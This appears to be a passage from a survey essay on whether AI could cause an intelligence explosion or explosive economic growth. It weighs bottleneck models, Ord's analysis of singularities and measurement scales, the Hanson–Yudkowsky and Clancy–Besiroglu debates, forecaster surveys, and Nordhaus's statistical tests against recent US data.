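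Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts more of the model and mainly disputes the dates. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's faster scenario, and attributes almost all of the difference to robots. He expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, but reads Jones's slower simulation as placing this in the 2040s or later. He thinks σ will stop mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link.

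That is too strong, because σ would still determine how much a shortage of energy or materials limited output, and he expects such limits himself. He is right that a forecast based on slow human labor fails if robots soon do that labor. But his evidence is mostly about mental tasks. He points to METR's finding that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, and cites two robotics papers to support his claim that the pattern extends to physical work. Jones's counterexample is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Robots that can learn many tasks might spread faster than cars that only drive, but they will also need factories, maintenance and customers who trust them.

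### A model with both kinds of explosion

Coey grants that critics of a model need to offer an alternative model. The model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which offered a way around the compute objection, combines the two meanings of an explosion. In it, AI speeds up both its own improvement and the growth of the economy that pays for it.

Growth explodes when each round of improvement is larger than the one before. This happens if the returns to research (r) in each field, times the share of its research that AI does, add up to more than 1 across all fields. The share matters because 1% more effective computing power amounts to less than 1% more research if AI does only part of the work. The returns matter because each field turns extra research into progress at its own rate. The results are added together because better software and better chips both increase effective computing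 power.

Their thresholds correspond to an r of 1 for software and 5 for hardware.

| Where AI does the work | Total if AI did all of it | Share AI must do for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 1 | All of it only reaches the threshold |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Every sector | About 7.7 | 13% |

Fully automating software research puts growth exactly at the threshold, so a little automation anywhere else is enough to cause an explosion. This explains the six-year simulation, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere. Software contributes 1 to the total and hardware 0.25, which together exceed the threshold of 1. The wider economy adds less than 2 even when AI does everything, partly because research outside computing has steeply diminishing returns.

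These percentages are very low compared with Jones and Tonetti's results, mainly because Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 1, which rules out bottlenecks.

The history of computers counts against this assumption. If σ were 1, computers' share of income would stay constant as they got cheaper and rise as they took over new tasks. In US private business, their share fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though firms now use computers for far more tasks. Jones and Tonetti take this as evidence that σ is below 1. They also cite estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor that average about 0.3, with recent ones between 0.4 and 0.7. These should be upper limits for σ across tasks, because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

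Fast enough automation could still make up for bottlenecks, and Jones and Tonetti's equations show roughly how fast it would have to be. As long as capital's share of income is stable,

growth of output per person = improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)

If σ is 0.3 and people improve by 0.5% a year, growth of 30% requires machines to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year. If σ is 0.5, the figure is 15%. The historical rate is 1.7%, so automation would have to be about ten times as fast. People still did 19% of tasks in 2023, and a decade of automation at 21% a year would leave them with about 2%. For growth to keep accelerating, the rate of automation would have to keep rising too.

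Automation could plausibly go that fast for a while in office work, since a new model can reach millions of users within weeks. That pace would be much harder to reach in construction or nursing, where someone has to build robots for each workplace. An intelligence explosion could produce better designs for robots and the factories that make them, but those factories would take time to build.

### Measuring the weak links

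Measuring the elasticity of substitution across tasks and the speed at which machines take over the last human tasks would do most to settle the disagreement. The falling price of AI makes the elasticity easier to estimate. Economists could choose a fixed set of tasks that AI already does, such as writing routine code or translating documents, and follow what firms spend on them as the price drops. If those tasks take a shrinking share of firms' costs, the elasticity is below 1. The set should stay fixed because AI's share of total spending could rise just because AI was taking over new tasks. Economists should also follow the same firms for several years, since a firm that has had time to reorganize around cheap AI may find it easier to replace other inputs.

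Economists could start measuring the pace of automation by directly observing who or what does each task, instead of using ChatGPT's estimates. Robots will be the most informative cases. If by about 2030 they can rewire an old building or care for a confused patient as well as an ordinary worker and at lower cost, the slower simulation will be badly wrong. If they still need a person nearby in 2035, the forecast of 30% growth by 2040 will look very unlikely.

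Which tasks remain also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sports. Machines could build growing numbers of chips, robots and power plants even if people still did both of those jobs. But if a single step in building a chip factory still needed scarce human specialists, it could delay all the others. Researchers could therefore learn more about the chance of a runaway by listing the tasks people still do in producing chips, robots and energy than by estimating the share of all tasks that people still do.

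## What quantity would explode, and whether measurement could show it

Economists can track runaway growth in output because they measure output in money, so two identical factories count for twice as much as one. Intelligence has no such unit. Two copies of a chess program don't add up to a program that plays twice as well, and people don't agree on what "twice as well" would mean. Anyone looking for an intelligence explosion in data therefore has to decide what to measure.

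### An explosion of labor

Most recent models avoid the problem by letting A stand for computational efficiency, so the quantity that explodes is the supply of AI labor. Ord points out that an explosion of intelligence itself still has to be modeled.

More labor doesn't guarantee more ability. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Ord thinks that in fields with no clear way to rate an answer, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power. Efficiency could then become infinite in a mathematical model while the AI remained worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

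In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast "effective compute" is growing. They multiply yearly gains in computing power per dollar (1.5-fold), spending (2.5-fold) and the efficiency of algorithms (3-fold), and round the result down to tenfold a year. Ten years at that pace would be a ten-billion-fold increase. They leave open whether capability would grow in proportion to effective compute or by only one equal step for each tenfold increase, or ten steps in the decade. Steps in capability can be called equal only if a scale for measuring capability has already been chosen.

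### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

The choice of quantity affects how fast progress appears, as chess ratings show. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. If a program gains 40 points a year while its opponent stays the same, its Elo rating rises linearly, but its odds of winning, ignoring draws, grow exponentially, multiplying by 10 every ten years.

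| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

In the three columns, which all describe the same games, the program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially, and its share of games won levels off.

This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments against an intelligence explosion. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. He infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, and invites opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. The odds of winning are such a measure for chess.

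However, Thorstad also asks for a link between the measure and the ability to design AI. If computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, as the number of transistors on a chip might suggest, someone must explain why that kind of intelligence brings a proportional gain in that ability. Neither Elo points nor odds come with such an explanation, so the chess record is weak evidence for either side.

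General measures of AI have the same problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, with a gap of zero giving 50%. On this scale, the best models improved by a steady 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues then compared the scale with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The best fit was

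time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

By this formula, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year. The same AI progress was therefore linear in these units and exponential in time horizon, and both are reasonable scales.

### What survives a change of scale

A finite-time singularity remains one under many changes of scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one becomes infinite at some date, the other does as well. Whether growth is super-exponential depends more on the choice of scale. For example, a quantity grows super-exponentially if its logarithm grows exponentially, but the logarithm's own growth is only exponential.

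| Claim | Does it survive a switch to the logarithm? |
|---|---|
| This system is more capable than that one | Yes |
| Capability is growing exponentially | No |
| The percentage growth rate is rising | No |
| Capability becomes infinite at a certain date | Yes |
| The same systems arrive ten times sooner than they would have without AI researchers | Yes |

The last claim, "a decade of progress in a year", compares dates, not amounts of intelligence, so it has a meaning even without an agreed scale, as long as we can estimate what people would have achieved alone. By contrast, when Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill ask whether each step in capability takes less time than the last, they need some way to decide which steps are equal.

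The scale can also mislead someone measuring the growth exponent p. Suppose A starts at 1 and follows the usual equation with a p of 1.1, so that both A and its logarithm become infinite at time 10. A researcher who recorded the logarithm would at first find that a 1% rise in it increased its rate of change by less than 1%. This would look like diminishing returns until time 6.3, when A had grown about 22,000-fold.

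### When infinity means 100%

Some pairs of measures differ because only one has a maximum. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Share of tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
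| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows the usual equation with a growth exponent of 2, so it has a finite-time singularity in month 10, even though the improvement that month is the same size as in every earlier month. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity because it results from the choice of measure. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that his choice of coordinates had caused it.

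Ord considers METR's time horizon somewhat like a mean time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system could do the kinds of task in METR's test, mostly routine professional work on a computer, with perfect reliability, however long the tasks were. The system might still be bad at learning from a few examples or at learning continually, and other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing power. METR also says that its current test, whose longest tasks take people 16 hours, can't estimate longer horizons.

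A time horizon also measures how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works. Ord therefore doubts that time horizons rising to infinity would make AI generations much shorter. A nearly vertical rise in time horizons would show that AI had become very reliable at the tasks measured, but it would be poor evidence of runaway growth in intelligence.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

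The usual equation, with its rate of change proportional to A^p, has no room between exponential growth and a singularity. Economists use a power of A because it is convenient, and Ord asks what happens without that restriction. If the rate of change is any positive function f(A), the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity exactly when this total is finite. Growth is super-exponential under a weaker condition, that f(A)/A rises without limit.

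A rate of change of A log A meets only the weaker condition. If A starts at 2, successive doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. These times keep getting shorter, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. A passes 1,000 at about time 2.3 and 2^1000 at about time 6.9, and remains finite at every later time. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows double-exponentially. If the rate of change were A² instead, A would become infinite at time 0.5.

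Such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord grants that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow here, and that growth would fall below it if research became even slightly harder.

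Rising growth rates don't imply a singularity, though many people would see a curve heading for infinity. If a measure of AI, A, grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

### The loop in discrete steps

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any research. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also grows in steps. If they are 30 meters apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. It is reasonable to treat growth as continuous when the steps are that short, but a step in AI development can take months.

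Ord therefore follows the loop turn by turn. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let each turn add some gain to A. His theorem is that A has a singularity if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains add up without limit.

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two processes, which the table compares from a starting value of 1.

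| | Huge gains | Tiny gains |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by turn n | 1/n | 1/n^1.01 |
| Effect of turn n | Multiplies A by 2^A | Adds 1/n to A |
| A after four turns, at about time 2.1 | A number with 620 digits | About 3.1 |
| Singularity | Never | At about time 101 |

Only the process with tiny gains has a singularity, because its generation times shrink just fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. The theorem correctly shows that generation time drives singular growth. But the example shows that whether growth is singular can be a poor guide to how powerful AI will become within any period that people care about.

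*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, notes that a larger gain doesn't automatically shorten the time to the next generation. Checking each new system may even take more resources. One turn of the loop can take seconds when an AI system rewrites the software that directs its work, but Ord expects gains from such rewrites to run out unless the underlying model improves too. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

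### What happens when generations stop getting shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. If they reach a floor and each generation improves A by the same percentage, he expects an explosion to go through several phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly today's pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generations get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
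3. Generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose every generation doubles A, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. If generations can keep getting shorter without limit, A becomes infinite at month 40. If no generation can take less than a month, A follows the same path until nearly month 37, when it has doubled seven times. It then reaches about 1,000 times its starting level by month 40 and keeps doubling every month. That growth, about 4,000-fold a year, would be extraordinary, but it would not be a singularity.

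Growth could also stay super-exponential after generation time reaches its minimum, if each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last. This happens in Li and colleagues' model with a fixed delay. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

The ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence. Ord lists lower ceilings, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and a lack of training data about things people rarely write down. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels. His paper studies the most explosive possibilities rather than the most likely ones. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026, reports that Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

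### Is there one quantity, in one machine?

So far A has been a single number, and in Good's version it belongs to a single machine. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject both assumptions. They say intelligence is "high-dimensional and relational, not a single quantity", and that even human intelligence belongs to groups. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They argue that past leaps in intelligence came from new ways of cooperating, such as language, writing and law. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and to resemble the growth of a city.

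Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. It can mean an individual's cognitive abilities, which IQ tests try to measure, or the power to achieve a wide range of goals. Landing people on the Moon took factories, fuel, money and centuries of accumulated knowledge as well as clever engineers. Humanity's power to achieve its goals has grown enormously over the past 20,000 years, though human brains have hardly changed.

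Supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis see the unchanging human brain as a limit on progress that AI would remove. Someone who credits tools and institutions with most past progress can conclude instead that better minds would speed it up only modestly. Historical evidence can't settle the disagreement, because individual ability has never risen quickly enough for anyone to observe the effect.

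One reply is that the feedback loop doesn't need general intelligence. Thorstad, though a critic of the hypothesis, notes that its supporters may be able to restate their arguments without that concept. They need only some ability that helps AI systems build successors with more of the same ability, such as skill at AI research. I. J. Good's loop still works with this change, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because runaway growth in AI research skill need not bring equal gains in medicine or diplomacy.

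Genewein and colleagues reply that a single scale is at least coherent. They use a measure that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007. It averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could represent and gives simpler tasks more weight. The scale's theoretical maximum is the score of AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. They also count millions of copies of an AI working together as one system. They call that system superintelligent if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in no more than about a tenth of the time.

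This answers the objection that a single scale makes no sense, but it doesn't supply a usable unit, because nobody can calculate the exact score of a real system. Ho and colleagues built a usable scale, though they admit that one number can't capture everything a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the scale predicted on a programming test, and several of them scored lower than predicted on a test involving images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern.

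The objection is weaker against models of a labor explosion, because they already describe a population of AI researchers. A society of agents that improves its members and its own organization still forms a feedback loop. Evans and colleagues also report that AI models trained to reason produce something like a debate among several points of view, and that strengthening this debate makes the models more accurate. If so, one machine can contain a society, so the two are less distinct than they first appear. When Evans and colleagues write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", they are describing a change in how minds are organized, which need not involve acceleration.

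### Whether anyone could tell

Ord argues that even if researchers agreed on a measure of capability and recorded it perfectly, they could neither confirm nor rule out a coming singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. The condition for a singularity depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and researchers can only observe the levels that AI has already reached. Weak growth now could give way to explosive growth later, or the reverse. He therefore treats a measured growth exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it.

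*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) is more optimistic about measurement. It argues that researchers can estimate growth exponents from observed data, and that an exponent that stays above 1 for a sustained period, while resources are not yet a constraint, supports the explosive case. This is compatible with Ord's view. Ruling out a singularity is harder because the framework requires the exponent to stay at or below 1 at all sufficiently high levels of capability, which nobody can observe in advance.

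Real data leave even more room for disagreement. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons that METR had described as growing exponentially, and found that the curve's steepest point had already passed. Estimates from later in 2026 suggested that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled, which counts against an early slowdown. But Ge and colleagues mainly wanted to show that the exponential forecasts were fragile.

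Li and colleagues calculate how well an ideal observer could tell whether progress is accelerating or steadily exponential. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, more often as capability rises, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. Li and colleagues again use Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, with an initial capability doubling time of about 4.5 months. The observer sees every improvement and must have at most a 5% chance of mistaking either pattern for the other.

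| Each improvement raises capability by | Date of the explosion (5% to 95% range) | Improvements the observer needs to see | Average time until then | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

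If progress comes in many small steps, the observer can recognize acceleration with more than half of the time still left. If it comes in a few large steps, the warning arrives near the end. The number of improvements needed is approximately

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next. Making ℓ eight times smaller only quadruples the number needed. Smaller steps also come more often, so the observer reaches a decision sooner.

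These figures are close to a best case, because the observer knows the starting pace and what ℓ would be if growth were accelerating. If ℓ could be any positive number, no fixed number of observations would be enough, since a small enough ℓ would be too close to steady growth to detect. The test also compares only two possibilities, so it can't distinguish growth that will reach a singularity from growth that will soon hit a floor on generation time.

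Even an observer who knew every parameter could not predict the date of the explosion precisely. If each improvement doubles capability, the time left averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5% to 95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. These ratios stay the same however close the explosion is. Li and colleagues calculate that if a response takes twelve months to prepare, work must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months for the response to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. Their own example starts at 4.5 months, which is too late to meet that requirement.

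Uncertainty about the returns to research (r) adds a chance of a much longer wait. Using a range of r based on one published estimate, Li and colleagues find a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years, because r may be only just above 1. They present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Their model leaves out limits on computing power and data, and nobody knows how large a typical improvement is.

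Improvement is also hard to define. Outsiders see papers and product releases, and a result may turn out to be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, then withdrew three the next day because of a sign error.

Generation times would be easier to track. Ord suggests that requiring leading AI companies to report them may be good policy, especially for the two main stages of training. Companies already know when each training run starts and ends, and measuring the time between them doesn't depend on the choice of intelligence scale. Shrinking generation times would not prove that a singularity was coming, but a singularity could not happen while generation times stayed above a fixed minimum.

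## Why economists and technologists read the same evidence differently

Even if AI companies reported every generation time, people would still disagree about what the figures meant for the world, partly because economists and technologists learn different habits of argument. One person can have both sets of habits. Herbert Simon won the Turing Award in computer science in 1975 and the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), he made two forecasts that Nordhaus thought conflicted. He predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can, and that productivity would not accelerate greatly.

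Simon based the first forecast on what computer programs were starting to do, and the second on economic reasoning. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that people can keep earning a living even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 letters or build 10 chairs in an hour, and a person can write five letters or build five chairs. If machines are scarce, their owners will use them for letters and people will build chairs. But the principle doesn't determine how many machines there will be. If factories can keep making more cheaply, machines will eventually build the chairs too, and people will earn no more for a chair than it costs to run a machine to build one. Nordhaus bases his objection to Simon on the same point.

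Simon's twenty years ended in 1985 without such machines. Productivity has grown since 1965 without a great acceleration, as he predicted, but because his first forecast was wrong, the record can't show whether he was right to combine the two forecasts.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the use of past growth

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how far such a record can guide forecasts of AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected their blog posts. ("Foom" means a very sudden take-off.)

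Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson thought bursts of mutual improvement were common but usually ran out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

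Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about computers, and he had a skilled team and years to work. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without becoming radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need a few big insights but also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should do better than Engelbart's.

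Hanson's later post, "Test Near, Apply Far", explains the method behind this. New theories are easy to invent, so he wanted people to test them on familiar cases with plenty of data before applying them to the distant future. Economists had tested their ideas about innovation on many industries, but nobody had tested Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improving minds that way.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was missing a step, because the tools helped his team but left their brains unchanged. He put most weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. In his 2013 paper, which the book reprints, Yudkowsky supported this reply with an argument from economics. Robert Lucas had warned in 1976 against predicting the effects of a new policy from data collected under an old one. For example, higher inflation had gone with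 lower unemployment for years, but when governments tried to exploit this, workers and firms came to expect the inflation and the relationship broke down. Yudkowsky thought growth figures were similarly a poor guide to AI, because people with unchanged brains had done all the research behind them.

The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust a trend once its cause has changed, but it doesn't supply a new trend. Lucas wanted economists to build models from things a policy wouldn't change, such as people's preferences. A forecaster of AI would likewise need to know what stays the same when machines do the research, which might include the time it takes to grow a cell culture. Those assumptions need testing too, so Hanson's demand for evidence still applies.

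Hanson and Yudkowsky each conceded some points. Hanson accepted that long-run trends are only weak evidence about the future, and that deep theoretical insights can be more powerful than fitting curves. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's list of factors that determine how far one competitor pulls ahead of the rest, and Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to it. Yudkowsky also limited his claims to broad qualitative conclusions, without dates or growth rates, and called this method the "weak inside view". They still disagreed about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

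Their professions don't fully explain this gap. Hanson had calculated that the world economy might one day double within weeks, and Yudkowsky took his best reply to Hanson from an economist. They disagreed mostly about whether one small team could achieve such rapid growth alone.

### The same 2% growth, two forecasts

Fifteen years later, economist Matt Clancy and research scientist Tamay Besiroglu disagreed almost as widely, though both used economists' growth models. In *The Great Inflection?*, they debated what would happen if AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. This rate is lower than the usual 30% threshold, but it has to last longer. If such AI arrived, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, while Clancy put it at 10% to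 20%. Besiroglu also thought such AI was about 80% likely to arrive this century, which puts his overall estimate at about 52%.

Both started from the steady 2% growth of the twentieth century. Clancy explained it with a simple version of Aghion and colleagues' automation model, applied to invention. In this model, every task is essential, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and the displaced workers move to the tasks that are left. Each task also takes 1% more work than the year before, so the two effects cancel and growth never accelerates. He pointed out that machines took over much of the work of dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand, and growth stayed at about 2%.

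Besiroglu thought this history had little bearing on AI. Earlier inventions replaced people in small parts of production, and firms had to reorganize at great expense to use them. AI that could do everything a person can might take over many tasks at once. He also expected bottlenecks to matter less than Clancy expected. He estimated that if AI did 75% of all tasks, the economy might need ten times as many digital workers to get the same effect as doubling all human labor. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes less than two years.

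In Clancy's model, growth depends heavily on the pace of automation. If machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1%, and each task still became 1% harder, growth would rise from 2% to 20% in about 24 years. People would then still be doing about 8% of the tasks. Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely requires either accelerating automation or full automation, so by this point the two disagreed mainly about whether AI would bring one of these.

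The words "most or all" may also explain some of the gap. If machines do every task in Clancy's model, growth becomes self-reinforcing. If they do 90%, research goes ten times as fast, which would count as explosive only if that pace lasted a decade even as ideas kept getting harder to find. Clancy also cautioned that economists simplify their models to explain ordinary growth, and a simplification that is harmless when growth is 2% might be badly wrong at 20%. This is a good reason not to be very confident either way about a growth explosion.

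### What larger groups expect

Debates like these attract people with strong views. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed larger groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They forecast US growth twice, first using their own expectations about AI and then assuming rapid progress by 2030.

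In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Autonomous researchers do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. The table gives median forecasts of annual real GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
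| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

AI experts forecast faster growth than economists, but both groups' forecasts are much closer to ordinary growth than to explosive growth. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median AI expert saw only a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 9.3%. That rate is less than a third of the usual threshold for explosive growth. The groups also had similar expectations about AI itself. The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and the average AI expert gave 62%.

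Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centers. Slow adoption is a convincing reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when firms would have had at least fifteen years to use machines that could work in any factory. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, those who forecast the fastest growth tended to expect AI to make major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh such obstacles.

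Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about capability. But the survey may not fully separate these two kinds of disagreement. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects excellent office software and household robots could both choose the rapid scenario as the best match. Their growth forecasts would then assume different technology, but Karger and colleagues would count the difference between them as a disagreement about economics.

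The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished it, which took eight hours on average, and only two of the economists came from the group of well-known experts. It also ended before most of the acceleration that researchers reported in 2026.

Economists were similarly cautious in a 2018 survey cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where their median forecast for world growth from 2010 to 2100 was 2% a year. AI researchers can seem cautious too, depending on the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey with median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The paper attributes the 69-year gap to the time needed to deploy AI, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions.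 Asking about "tasks" in one and "occupations" in the other probably caused much of the gap, which is a reason not to treat any of these medians as a settled belief.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus looked for evidence in economic statistics instead. If computers and software were replacing labor easily enough to cause a runaway in output, his model implies that six things should happen:

- productivity growth should rise
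- capital should receive a growing share of income
- the stock of capital should grow faster than output
- capital goods should get cheaper more quickly
- information capital, such as computers and software, should make up more of all capital
- wages should grow faster

The hypothesis failed most of these tests when applied to US data. Capital's share of income was rising, as the hypothesis requires, but so slowly that Nordhaus thought a Singularity was at least about a century away.

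Recent figures are available for three of the tests. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year. Karger and colleagues give recent growth in total factor productivity. The other figures come from Jones and Tonetti's data on private business and a December 2026 International Business Times report on employees' share of national income.

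| Test | Sign of a coming runaway | Recent US figures |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Rising | Output per hour up 2.1% in a year; total factor productivity up 1.0% a year on average over the five years to 2025 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising toward 100% | 42% in private business in 2023, against an average of 35% since 1950; employees' share of national income down to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 |
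| Information capital | A growing share of capital | Computers' share of private business income down from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% |

Productivity still shows no sign of runaway growth. It rose 2.1%, which is close to the long-run growth rate of US income per person and at the low end of the range for the past two years. Total factor productivity has grown more slowly than its postwar average of 1.2%.

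Capital's share of income has risen further, which Nordhaus treated as a sign of a runaway. If employees' share stays below half for all of 2026, that will be the first full year below half since records began in 1929. The rest of income includes taxes and the earnings of the self-employed as well as income from capital. A rising capital share also has other possible causes, such as firms gaining more power to set prices. Computers' share of income has fallen, whereas a runaway should raise it. However, this isn't quite the measure Nordhaus used, and the figures predate most of the recent spending on AI.

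A serious objection to all six tests is that they could not reveal a threshold the economy has not yet crossed. They would give plenty of warning of a runaway in which computers replace labor gradually, as in Nordhaus's 70-year simulation. But if a company builds a machine that can do a worker's whole job, the elasticity of substitution itself may change, and the tests would have given the same results the day before as ten years earlier.

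Clancy's model has such a threshold, because growth starts to feed on itself when machines take over the last task. The tests are therefore useful evidence that ordinary computers have not been leading toward runaway growth, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do everything a person can do. Supporters of the tests can fairly reply that a new machine has to spread before it changes the economy, and that profits, wages and investment would start to shift as it spread. The tests might then give some warning of explosive growth, but they would not warn that the machine was coming.

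### The evidence of late 2026

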